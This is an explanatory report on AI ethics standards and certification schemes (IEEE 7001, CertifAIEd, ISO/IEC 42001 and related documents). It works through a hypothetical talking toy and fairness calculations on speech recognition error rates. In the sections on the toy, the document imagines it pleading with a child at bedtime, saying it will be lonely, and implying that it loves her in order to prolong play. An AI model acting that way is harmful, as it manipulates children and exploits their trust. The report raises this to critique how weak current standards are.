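High transparency levels for investigators could be a problem in a home. A recorder that captures everything before an accident is sensible in a delivery robot but would be alarming in a bedroom. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with privacy, and that a toy's explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

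They demonstrate the scoring on RoboTED, an invented product very similar to the talking toy. It is a teddy bear with Wi-Fi, cloud speech recognition, a chatbot and cameras for eyes. An earlier risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the bear, trust it too much or believe that it cared for her. The bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because parents get a manual explaining these risks, as well as an online visual guide. It reaches only level 1 for the public, by announcing that it is a robot whenever it wakes. It reaches level 2 for each of the three expert groups, with a certificate of electrical toy safety, a data log and an ethical risk assessment that lawyers can see.

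A bear with these scores could still make a child believe that it loves her, since the manual only warns her parents that this may happen. The bear would not have to do much for the visiting friend either, because warnings and information about what a system records start above level 1 for the public, and RoboTED does not score above that level. The other worked example, a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, reaches level 2 for the public. It has visible cues showing where its sensors are and a published explanation of what it stores. Its log contains no personal data, which is much easier to arrange for a vacuum cleaner than for a toy that works by listening to a child.

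A product complies with the draft standard if it reaches level 1 for any one of the five groups, so a decent manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want makers to report the scores for all five groups. They leave the choice of suitable levels to an ethical risk assessment of each product, so a regulator would have to decide which levels a toy needs before enforcing the standard.

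They also call 7001 a process standard, because it doesn't specify how a maker should provide each kind of transparency. As the terms are used here, it is partly a product standard, because a tester can ask the robot a question or open its log.

The groups may not need different information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of generative AI, found that three stakeholder groups wanted much the same from transparency, above all help in judging whether a system was accurate and how far to trust it. Current practice served some groups better than others, in a pattern consistent with how much influence each had over the systems. That is a good reason to keep separate scores, which would show when a product's maker is open with certifiers but tells bystanders almost nothing.

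So far the clearest documented use of 7001 is in research. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment in which researchers used the standard to design what a service robot told people. They gave participants more and better information, supported by gestures and signs in the room.

### Privacy, bias, emulated empathy and children

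Four other IEEE standards deal directly with problems the toy raises. IEEE 7002 sets requirements for an engineering process that considers privacy in any product or service using personal data. As a process standard, it could require the toy's maker to work out where recordings go, but it would not set a deadline for deleting them.

IEEE 7003 covers algorithmic bias. For the toy, the main concern is that the software will fail to recognise the speech of a child with a stammer or an accent. IEEE 7014, published in 2024, covers emulated empathy, which includes systems that detect, respond to or imitate human emotions. It is probably the closest match for a toy that reacts when a child sounds upset, because general principles such as fairness and transparency hardly address whether a machine should imitate sadness.

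IEEE 2089, a 2021 standard outside the 7000 series, is a framework for age-appropriate digital services. It builds on principles from 5Rights, a British children's rights charity. The toy, the parents' app and the shop for extra stories together form a digital service for children, so 2089 is a better starting point for the company than most AI standards. But because the framework covers digital services in general, the company still has to work out how it applies to a product without a screen, which a child may use before she can read.

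IEEE also has a project on nudges, P7008, which defined them as open or hidden suggestions or manipulations meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. A toy that mentions the extra stories at bedtime fits this definition. The project began in 2017, and the IEEE Standards Association's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)* page still listed it as a draft in about early 2024.

### How CertifAIEd works

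CertifAIEd is IEEE's scheme for certifying the ethics of AI products. It has four sets of criteria, which the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* page summarises as transparency (clear and explainable choices in design and operation), accountability (human oversight and responsibility for outcomes), algorithmic bias (preventing unfair or harmful outputs) and privacy (safeguarding personal data and identity). An assessment may use all four sets or only those most relevant to the product.

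The process has four phases, set out in the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification*:

1. In the enquiry, the company and IEEE's experts agree on the scope of the system to assess.
2. In ethics profiling, they judge its ethical risks and choose the criteria that apply.
3. In the assessment, the company provides evidence for each criterion and compiles it into a Case for Ethics.
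4. For certification, a separate certifier reviews the file and, if satisfied, issues the certificate and the mark.

A CertifAIEd certifier works mainly from documents, whereas a laboratory would test a toy's battery or a camera's password directly. The price depends on the size of the system and the scope of the assessment, according to IEEE Europe's *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification*.

In 2026 IEEE added a cheaper option. Under the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*, a licensed assessor can do a basic review of a product and list it in a registry with the logo "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". The assessor pays $999 a year for the licence, with a free first year for those who already held the credential in February 2026. The company pays $499 a year for each listing and can later upgrade to full certification for a single payment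 of $2,999, minus the listing fee.

IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification. A parent in a toy shop is unlikely to know that. She would see the name CertifAIEd on the box either way, and even people who work with standards can easily miss the difference between "assessed" and "certified".

### Certified products and trained people

The first real-world test of CertifAIEd was on a program that sorts customer emails for Wien Energie, an energy supplier in the City of Vienna's utility group. The company receives more than 1,000 of these emails a day, and the program assigns each one to one of about 15 categories. An employee then reads the email and replies. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the group, describes the process in the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*.

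Five IEEE experts rated how likely the program was to undermine each of 26 ethical values. They classed it as low-risk and chose accountability as the most relevant set of criteria. The group then had to provide evidence on 43 points, from error analysis to human authority over the system. It submitted a 150-page Case for Ethics with screenshots, meeting minutes, organisation charts and technical documents. IEEE's experts commented on every point and approved the certificate. Schabus found their suggestions for improvement useful, but he does not describe any change to the program as a result.

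In November 2021 the IEEE Standards Association's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) announced that Vienna was the first city to earn the mark. The assessment tested one low-risk program against part of one of the four sets of criteria. If a program that sorts emails needs 150 pages of documentation, a toy that talks to small children will presumably need many more, and a start-up may not have anyone to write them.

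The Austrian logistics start-up Digicust also holds a CertifAIEd certificate, which the testing company TÜV SÜD (2024) announced as the first it had issued. Certification took about a year and ended in the summer of 2024, according to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust*.

Neither of these systems is a consumer device. IEEE keeps a public registry of certified products, but its entries were not readable in early December 2026. The number of certified products could therefore be two or many more, and they may include a consumer device such as a speaker or a toy.

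Much better figures exist for people. The IEEE Standards Association's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd* page lists about 300 authorised assessors, from Brazil to Malaysia. Silicon Canals' earlier *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* put the number at 167 people in 28 countries. A separate register on the association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Professional Certification* page had about 240 entries in November 2026, and 19 of those people also held a further qualification as assessors. Many names appear on both lists, so the 300 and the 240 cannot be added.

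These numbers measure interest in training. To earn IEEE's professional certificate, a person needs a year's experience of using AI at work and must pass an exam. Lawyers, insurance underwriters and human resources staff can qualify. The certificate costs $1,198 for IEEE members and $1,448 for everyone else, including the self-study course. An employee of the toy company could earn one without assessing any products, and it would not certify the toy.

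## What do the ISO/IEC standards ask, and what does a certificate prove?

IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme assesses individual AI products, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation behind the product. The largest AI companies advertise their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. CEPA calls the standard AI's first global trust mark, which is a little misleading because the certificate does not entitle a company to label its products.

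The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products with AI in them, including both the talking toy's maker and the firm that rents out the language model. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text without changes as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), and the account below follows that edition.

### From scope to correction

A company starts by deciding the scope of its AI management system, which is the set of activities and AI systems it will cover. The company must consider its own purpose and the needs of the people its AI affects, and it must document the scope, but it chooses what to include. The toy's maker could include the toy, the parents' app and the chatbot that answers customers' emails, or only the chatbot, in which case the certificate would not cover the toy or the app.

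Top management then writes an AI policy. The policy must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the system, and managers must give someone the authority to ensure that the company conforms to the standard. The guidance suggests that the policy also include principles for all the company's AI work. The company chooses these principles, and might copy the OECD's five or write its own.

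The company next carries out two assessments. The risk assessment covers consequences for the company, individuals and societies, and their likelihood where that applies. The company compares each risk with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The impact assessment covers only consequences for individuals and societies, and must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The company uses the results in the risk assessment.

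For the toy, one entry might be that a child says somebody is hurting her and the toy replies with a joke. The company might rate this risk as very serious but unlikely, and decide to have the software recognise such statements and give a fixed, careful response. The software will still miss some statements, and a designated manager has to formally accept the remaining risk. The company may show its impact assessment to parents, but it doesn't have to.

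Once the system is running, the company repeats both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes, which should include replacing the language model. It monitors its controls, has impartial auditors carry out internal audits, and reports the results to management.

If the company finds a "nonconformity", a failure to meet a requirement, it must correct the fault and deal with the consequences. It then looks for the cause, checks for similar faults elsewhere, and reviews whether the correction worked. This is probably the most useful part of the standard for a family with a complaint, but it depends on what the company required. Suppose a father reports that the toy told his daughter it was lonely. The company has a nonconformity to investigate if it had a rule against such replies, but without that rule the reply may not count as one.

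### The 38 controls

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, or measures for limiting risk. *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), a study by Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks on AI suppliers, left out a breakdown of the controls by group because secondary sources contradicted one another. The text of the standard gives the correct breakdown.

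| Group | Controls | What they could mean for the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | A written AI policy that managers review regularly |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Clear responsibilities, and a way for staff to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computers and people the toy depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | A documented study of effects on children, bystanders and society |
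| Life cycle | 9 | Design requirements, tests, a release plan, monitoring and event logs |
| Data | 5 | Records of where recordings came from, and rules on their quality |
| Information for others | 4 | Instructions for parents, a way to report harm, a plan for announcing incidents |
| Use | 3 | Rules for using AI responsibly and only as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | A clear division of duties with the language model's owner |

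A company does not have to use all 38 controls, and it may add its own. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can justify leaving a control out on the grounds that its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. Two certified toy makers could therefore have quite different controls.

Most controls require the company to define, document or set up something, but leave the content to the company. For example, the control on testing requires it to specify how it will test an AI system and by what criteria. The guidance in Annex B suggests that these criteria could include acceptable error rates, and that the company should record any factors that excuse poor performance, such as background noise in speech recognition.

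The maker of the toy that understands only 70 out of 100 sentences from children who stammer could set 70 as the minimum for every group of children, test the toy properly and record a pass. An auditor could object if the company had no criteria or had ignored a bad result, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure that would let the auditor call 70 too low.

Annex B suggests that a company's impact assessment take into account the specific protection needs of groups such as children, elderly people and people with impairments. The company must consider this guidance when it plans its controls, but does not have to justify in its statement of applicability why it followed or ignored any part of it.

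A few controls are more concrete. The company must give outsiders a way to report harm from its AI, which would help the visiting friend's parents as well as the toy's owners. It must keep event logs at least while the AI is in use, so it would have to find a way to log events without storing more of a child's conversation than it needs. It must also have a process for checking that suppliers fit its approach to responsible AI.

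American companies may come to ISO/IEC 42001 from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. NIST has published a table that links the two, based on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy counted 281 links in the table and found that they all led to the standard's main clauses or the guidance in Annex B, and none to a control in Annex A. Annex B follows the numbering of Annex A, so a careful reader can usually find the matching control, but a company can't simply copy the table into a statement of applicability.

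### The companion documents

Several other documents supplement this system. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42005, which the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates to 2025, covers impact assessment, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the certifiers.

ISO/IEC TR 24368 (ISO, 2022) is the document that deals most directly with ethics. It is a technical report that gives an overview of ethical and social concerns and sets no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it or break it. The report introduces utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, the same three schools that IEEE 7000 turns into questions for a design team. It then covers 14 themes, from accountability and privacy to labour practices, and outlines how a company might review a project's ethics.

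The report states that it is not intended to advocate any specific set of values. It accordingly defines fairness as treatment that respects established facts, social norms and beliefs, and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. Notes add that views of fairness vary across cultures, generations, places and political opinions, and that fairness is not the same as a lack of bias. These points are sensible, and they would give engineers terms for discussing whether to narrow the gap in speech recognition for children who stammer or improve recognition for everybody, but they would not help them choose. This neutrality probably allowed national bodies from very different political systems to agree on a text.

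ISO 31700-1, from 2023, is closer to the toy in subject. It sets high-level requirements for privacy by design in consumer goods and services, whether or not they contain AI. It would help the toy's maker plan what happens to recordings, but it isn't meant to govern how the toy talks.

### How an audit would go

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 starts with two audits. In KPMG's outline of the process, the first covers documents, the second covers implementation, and shorter surveillance audits follow in the second and third years.

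At the toy company, the auditors would begin with the scope, the policy, the two assessments and the statement of applicability. They would look for gaps, such as a risk the company identified but never dealt with. In the second audit, they would check that people work as the documents describe. They might ask the engineer responsible for the toy's replies what she did after the last change of language model, then follow a parent's complaint from the first email to the correction.

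ISO/IEC 42006 is quite strict about who can audit for certification (ISO, 2025). An auditor needs 24 hours of relevant training and at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year with AI. Within the past five years, the auditor must also have spent at least ten days auditing management systems or taken part in three such audits. The audit team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

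A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits under another name. It may point out opportunities for improvement during an audit but may not recommend specific solutions. It also may not subcontract the work to another firm.

A company may earn a certificate even if the auditors never see its source code. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show them. It then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the company arranges access.

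Under the standard, auditors judge whether the company chose suitable tests for its own purposes, carried them out and acted on the results. The standard does not give them a test for the toy itself. It has no list of questions to ask the toy, no maximum storage time for recordings and no rule against pleading with a child at bedtime. Auditors may well see the toy during the audit, but finding out how it responds to a five-year-old over several weeks would require separate work.

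### What one certificate covers

The certification body LL-C (2026) issued Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen, a one-page certificate that gives customers limited information. It confirms that the company's AI management system complies with ISO/IEC 42001. Its scope covers the use of AI to support the development, operation and improvement of products, and the use of AI in consulting and internal processes.

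The wording does not name any product, so a customer would have to ask whether a particular AI feature fell within the scope. The certificate refers to version 2 of the company's statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026, but does not list the controls in it, so the customer would need that document too.

The last on-site audit took place on 2 April 2026, and the certifier made its decision a week later. The certificate runs until 8 April 2029, with the first surveillance audit due by April 2027. The certificate includes the sentence "This certificate does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services."

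LL-C included that sentence because ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate for an AI management system to carry that information, along with the version of the statement of applicability. A company that wants a mark on its product needs certification under a separate product scheme. The certifier may take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid repeating work, but the certificate alone is not enough. If the toy's maker printed "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the box, parents would reasonably assume that somebody had tested the toy, a misunderstanding the sentence is meant to prevent.

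### Cloud companies and device makers

CEPA lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies with certificates. The scope of a certificate matters at least as much for them as for Auditdata, since each runs many AI systems.

AWS announced its certification for four services in November 2024. Amazon Bedrock gives companies access to language models, Amazon Q Business is an assistant for office work, Textract extracts text from documents, and Transcribe turns speech into text. The certification does not cover Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's speakers. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings, meaning the auditors reported no faults in the management system. The toy's maker cannot learn from that result how accurately Transcribe transcribes the speech of a child with a stammer.

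If the maker built the toy on Transcribe and Bedrock, its speech recognition and language model would both come from a certified supplier. This would help somewhat with the maker's own risk assessment. It would not make the toy company certified, because AWS's auditors did not look at how another company instructs the model to talk to children.

Makers of consumer devices have also started to obtain certificates. The testing company SGS gave one to the Chinese smartphone maker vivo, according to the September 2026 press release *vivo获颁SGS ISO/IEC 42001认证 智能终端行业AI治理迈入体系化新阶段* (PR Newswire, 2026). *APR obtains two international AI certifications* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Korean beauty company APR announced a certificate the same month, along with a separate "AI Trust Mark". The published IEEE cases show no comparable adoption by consumer brands. Whether a certificate affects the products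 customers use depends, again, on its scope. A phone maker's certificate might cover the assistant on the phone, or only the software that sorts repair requests.

Certificate holders do not always explain this clearly. 1Stream, a South African company that sells customer service technology, obtained a certificate in 2026. In the announcement, *SA's first ISO-certified CX provider for AI*, its chief executive, von Maltitz (2026), first asks whether businesses can trust the AI that speaks to their customers, then presents the certificate as independent verification. He explains that the standard concerns governance, but a hurried reader would probably conclude that somebody had checked the AI itself.

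Certifiers can also claim more in their publicity than a certificate proves. In 2025 BSI wrote that certification shows that organisations develop and manage their AI systems responsibly, transparently and ethically.

### How many certificates exist?

Nobody has published an official total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The ISO Survey counts certificates for management-system standards each year. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* lists results for 16 standards, on subjects from food safety to road traffic, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. IAF CertSearch (2025), an online certificate database, also offers survey data only up to 2024.

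The remaining estimates come from companies with a commercial interest in certification. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number of certified organisations at fewer than 500 in early 2026. NovelVista, a training company, cited industry compilations of about 350 by mid-year and noted that ISO keeps no consolidated global count. The two figures are compatible, but neither company can have seen every certificate, and they may have drawn on the same lists. A few hundred is a reasonable guess for the first half of 2026.

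ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, had 96,709 certificates in the 2024 survey. If the estimates are roughly right, that is about 200 to 280 times as many as the AI management standard had. The comparison is a little unfair because the newer standard had been out for only a year at the time, but it does show that AI management certificates are still far too rare for buyers to expect them routinely.

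Growth in certification alone is unlikely to explain the large increases in the survey's figures. Certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 appear to have doubled in a year, from 47,291 in 2023, and those for workplace safety nearly tripled over the same period, from 185,166 to 542,527. ISO (2014) warned that totals in an earlier edition fluctuated because certifiers reported unevenly and some took part in one year but not the next.

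Interest in the standard seems to be much wider than certification. In October 2025, BSI, which sells certification, published research in which 26% of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. "Taking steps" could mean anything from a single meeting to a full management system, so the figure is better read as a measure of intention than of adoption.

### Checking the certifier

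Anyone can set up as a certifier, and the value of a certificate depends heavily on who issued it. BSI has warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited firms selling AI audits. Accreditation is the usual safeguard, but for ISO/IEC 42001 it became available in stages.

Certifiers could start selling certificates when ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. According to Tesseract Academy's timeline, the American body ANAB gave its first accreditation to the audit firm Schellman in September 2024, and the Dutch accreditation body approved BSI that December. ISO did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, the rules specific to AI certifiers, until July 2025. UKAS accredited BSI later that year, and ANAB did so in March 2026. By July 2026 the Italian body Accredia had accredited another certifier, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).

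Companies could therefore buy certificates for about nineteen months before there were written rules on what an AI auditor needed to know. Accreditation bodies that approved certifiers in this period relied on general rules for auditing management systems. AWS's certificate dates from that time, although its first surveillance audit came after the new rules. Early certificates still have some value, a view Tesseract Academy shares, but they carry less assurance about the auditors' knowledge of AI.

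The new rules also allow for a shortage of experienced people. An audit team leader should normally have taken part in three audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but until the end of 2027, three information security audits are accepted instead.

Public registers are of limited use to a buyer who wants to check a certificate. Tesseract Academy downloaded the UKAS register nine months after BSI announced its accreditation and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001 in 9,278 records. CertSearch does not let users list the certificates issued by a particular certifier. A supplier that doesn't appear in public registers may still have a certificate.

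Tesseract Academy therefore recommends asking a supplier for three things together:

- the certificate number
- the names of the certifier and its accreditation body, and the date when the accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 began
- the statement of applicability, or at least the list of excluded controls

A large retailer could ask the toy's maker these questions before stocking the toy, but a parent in the shop could not, and might not learn much from a list of excluded controls anyway.

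### The case for certifying the organisation

The strongest reason to certify a company is that its AI products change often. A laboratory's test results for the toy may be out of date once the maker replaces the language model, but a management system still applies. It requires the company to reassess the risks when it makes a significant change, and gives auditors a reason to ask the following year whether it did.

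Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, made a similar argument to CEPA. He said rigid laws struggle to keep pace with AI, whereas standards gave his company a structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. BSI adds that an information-security certificate doesn't cover some of the problems AI brings, including biased algorithms and overreliance on automation. For example, the toy could keep every recording secure and still persuade a child that it needs her.

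These arguments make ISO/IEC 42001 a sensible choice for a company that wants to find its own mistakes. But a careless company can satisfy much of the standard by drawing a narrow scope, setting undemanding criteria, accepting the remaining risk and documenting each step. Auditors may challenge an unreasonable choice, but the standard gives them few fixed criteria for doing so. Only a comparison of products from certified and uncertified companies could establish how often certified companies' products behave better in the home.

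The certificate also has less legal value in Europe than its supporters expected. ISMS.online described ISO/IEC 42001 as the leading candidate for a standard to help companies show they comply with the AI Act, but the first European standard designed for that purpose was EN 18286. European bodies have also adopted the ISO text as EN ISO/IEC 42001, according to the Estonian standards organisation EVS. That adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

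CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, one as a commercial credential and the other for its legal effect. Large companies can afford the duplication, but small ones may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

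## Why is it hard to turn an ethical principle into a requirement that can be tested?

Under ISO's drafting rules, a requirement is an objectively verifiable criterion that anyone who claims to conform to a standard must meet without deviation, while a recommendation suggests a course of action. In *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020) used this distinction to classify the statements in three well-known sets of AI principles. They relied on wording, generally treating "must" as a sign of a requirement and "should" as a sign of a recommendation.

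The OECD's principles contained 19 such statements, all of them recommendations. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* had 13 requirements among 43 statements, and the 2019 guidelines from an expert group advising the European Commission had 21 among 68. The expert group worded four of its six statements on privacy as requirements, but only one of six on fairness and one of nine on transparency. Even these figures overstate how many statements can be tested, because "AI must be fair" would count as a requirement although no tester could verify it.

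Drafters can write a verifiable requirement for a process, such as comparing how well a toy recognises speech from different groups of children, or for an outcome, such as a maximum failure rate.

Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, describes a trade-off between requiring a process and requiring an outcome. Auditors can verify a process fairly easily, but companies may treat it as box-ticking. An outcome requirement lets companies choose their methods, but it may be hard to audit, and companies may find ways to hit the target without solving the problem. Many standards mix the two. For example, ISO and IEC's technical reports on bias and on the robustness of neural networks introduce expectations about performance, but often without giving a number.

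### One badly behaved toy, five documents

Suppose the talking toy has two faults. It often fails to understand children with a particular accent, and when a child says goodnight, it tells her that it will be lonely. The maker has measured and recorded the accent problem, but nobody at the company regards the goodnight reply as a problem, because it makes children play for longer.

| Document | What it asks for | Evidence that would satisfy it | Could this toy pass? |
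|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI principles, 2023 | Safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to challenge decisions | Not specified; regulators may issue guidance | Yes, until a regulator explains what fairness means for toys |
| IEEE 7000 | A study of the values at stake, and design requirements that follow from them | Workshop records, a ranking of values and a Value Register | Yes, if nobody raised the pleading or executives gave it low priority |
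| IEEE 7001 (draft) | Level 1 transparency for at least one of five groups | A manual for parents, for example | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for assessing risks, choosing controls and correcting faults | Risk and impact assessments, and test results against the company's own criteria | Yes, if those criteria accept the failure rate and do not mention pleading |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people | A written assessment that covers children | Yes, because it sets no limit on harm |

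"Passing" means something different in each row. Nobody certifies companies against the UK principles, so the toy passes only in the sense that it breaks no definite rule. Under IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001, it passes if the company's files meet the documentation requirements, though an alert auditor who tried the toy at bedtime might ask why the files don't mention that it pleads.

The draft of IEEE 7001 comes closest to ruling out the toy, since "because I was sad" would not count as an honest answer to "why did you say that?" under it. But the maker can comply without offering such answers at all. In the hospital vacuum cleaner example from Winfield and colleagues, a quality-management certificate is enough to reach level 1 for lawyers and expert witnesses. The toy's maker could apparently comply by holding a certificate that concerns neither children nor AI.

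A company can also make a good toy and still fail to meet these standards. A small company might build one that understands every accent equally well and says goodnight politely, but if it kept no record of how it did so, it would fail IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 because auditors would have nothing to check.

### A fairness calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. The toy fails to understand 8% of requests from children in group A and 16% of requests from children in group B, who have a different accent. The engineers compare these results with three possible rules.

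Suppose the first rule for a toy that responds to speech is "be fair". One engineer points out that the toy misunderstands children in group B twice as often as other children. Another replies that it still understands 84% of what children in group B say, and that an adult stranger might do no better. Both engineers are relying on an ordinary meaning of "fair", so the rule doesn't settle whether the toy passes.

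Under the second rule, the company must measure and document the failure rate for each group. The toy passes, and it would also pass if the rates were 8% and 60%. The rule is still worth having, because a manager who sees both rates can't use an average to play down the gap between them.

The third rule limits the failure rate of the worst-served group to 1.5 times that of the best-served group. The toy fails because group B's rate of 16% is twice the best-served group's 8%, and the engineers know they have to bring it down to 12%. With a limit of 2.5, the same toy would pass. The principle of fairness alone doesn't determine which limit is right, so somebody has to choose one and defend it.

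Somebody also has to choose the measure. The same toy passes two of these four tests and fails the other two:

| Measure | Result | Invented limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of failure rates | 16 ÷ 8 = 2 | At most 1.5 | Fails |
| Difference between failure rates | 16 − 8 = 8 points | At most 10 points | Passes |
| Ratio of success rates | 84 ÷ 92 = 0.91 | At least 0.8 | Passes |
| Failure rate of the worse-served group | 16% | At most 15% | Fails |

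Another flaw in a limit on the ratio of failure rates is that the maker could meet it by making the toy worse for group A. If group A's failure rate rose from 8% to 11%, the ratio would fall to 1.45 and the toy would pass, without helping group B. An update that cut the rates to 4% for group A and 10% for group B would help both groups but raise the ratio to 2.5. A sensible rule would probably combine a limit on the ratio with a maximum failure rate for every group, and forbid makers to comply by making the product worse for anyone.

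The tester also needs enough recordings. With 100 requests from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.5, so the toy might serve both groups equally well or serve group B very badly. With 1,000 requests from each group, the interval narrows to between about 1.55 and 2.6, and the tester can be reasonably sure that the toy breaks a limit of 1.5. These intervals assume that the requests are independent, but requests from the same child resemble one another, so the tester needs recordings from many children.

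Widespread support for fairness does not settle any of these choices. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, describes fairness as an essentially contested concept, one that reasonable people interpret differently because of their political and philosophical beliefs. Developers have to turn it into narrower norms and then into technical requirements, and they must justify each step separately. In the 2019 count, 68 documents mention justice or fairness, but the organisations behind them have not thereby endorsed a ratio of 1.5.

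### The same measures on real speech systems

The invented ratio of 2 is close to what researchers have found. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a ratio of 1.8.

Koenecke and colleagues found that the gap was equally large when people spoke identical phrases, so they attributed it to the part of the software that handles sounds. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI risks, quotes this finding and classes the gap as one that the companies did not disclose before or after Koenecke and colleagues' study.

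Those systems are long out of date, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports how well two recent voice models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, answered spoken questions. OpenAI's model answered 93.8% correctly for speakers with a General American accent and 88.1% for speakers with a Mandarin accent. Google's model answered 94.6% and 89.8% correctly.

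The error rates are 6.2% and 11.9% for OpenAI's model and 5.4% and 10.2% for Google's. The gaps are only 5.7 and 4.8 points, but both models failed speakers with a Mandarin accent about 1.9 times as often. The results do not show that disparities have stayed the same since 2020, because wrong answers and wrong words are different measures and the groups differ. With these error rates, a company could truthfully describe its product as almost 90% accurate for every group, while a critic could truthfully say that it failed one group nearly twice as often as another.

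Comparing companies makes it even harder to set a limit. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four speech recognition systems on people from the Pacific Northwest of the United States who read out words in a fixed phrase. The table gives the word error rates for each group, including members of the Yakama, a Native American people. The last column divides each system's highest rate by its lowest.

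| System | White | Black | Chicano | Yakama | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% | 1.9 |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 1.7 |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% | 1.6 |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% | 1.7 |

Amazon's system has the worst ratio, although it made fewer errors for its worst-served group than any competitor made for its best-served group. A limit of 1.8 would have banned the system that made the fewest errors for every group in the study. IBM's system would have passed easily if the testers had compared only Black and white speakers, for whom its error rates were equal. The small differences between the ratios may be due to chance, because each group had only four speakers, but even with a larger sample a regulator would still have to decide what to measure and which groups to compare.

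The choice of recordings also matters. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) includes tests of large-v3, a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. Its error rate for men was 1.33 times its rate for women on one collection of recordings, but the two rates were equal on another. If a standard set a limit of 1.2 on this ratio, the same software would fail on the first collection and pass on the second.

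An outcome requirement is still possible, and engineers can reduce such gaps without making results worse for anyone. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* also describes a repair to a research model that cut the word error rate from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served accent and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served accent. The ratio of the two rates fell from 1.78 to 1.58, which would satisfy a limit of 1.6 but not one of 1.5.

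### A risk assessment of a toy bear

Speech recognition is one of the easier problems because testers can count the errors. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, also covers harms that are much harder to count. It defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. The 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of privacy, and suggests ways to reduce each one. BS 8611 is guidance, so it sets no requirements that a toy could fail.

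*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) applies the method to the invented teddy bear that later served as an example for IEEE 7001. The bear recognises its owner's face, tells stories, sings, and has a childminder mode that lets parents watch, listen and speak through it. The paper identifies 13 hazards and rates the likelihood of each as high, medium or low.

| Hazard | Rating | Proposed remedy |
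|---|---|---|
| People trip over the crawling bear | Medium | A crawling sound |
| The battery overheats | Medium | Safer rechargeable batteries |
| The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | A function that makes the bear "need to sleep" |
| The child believes that the bear has feelings for her | Medium | A chatbot that avoids language suggesting feelings |
| The child cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | A notice in childminder mode, and the parents' own voices |
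| Parents rely too much on the childminder mode | High | Removing it |
| The child finds the bear frightening | Low | A cartoon voice, and early trials with children |
| Hackers take over the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and good password protection |
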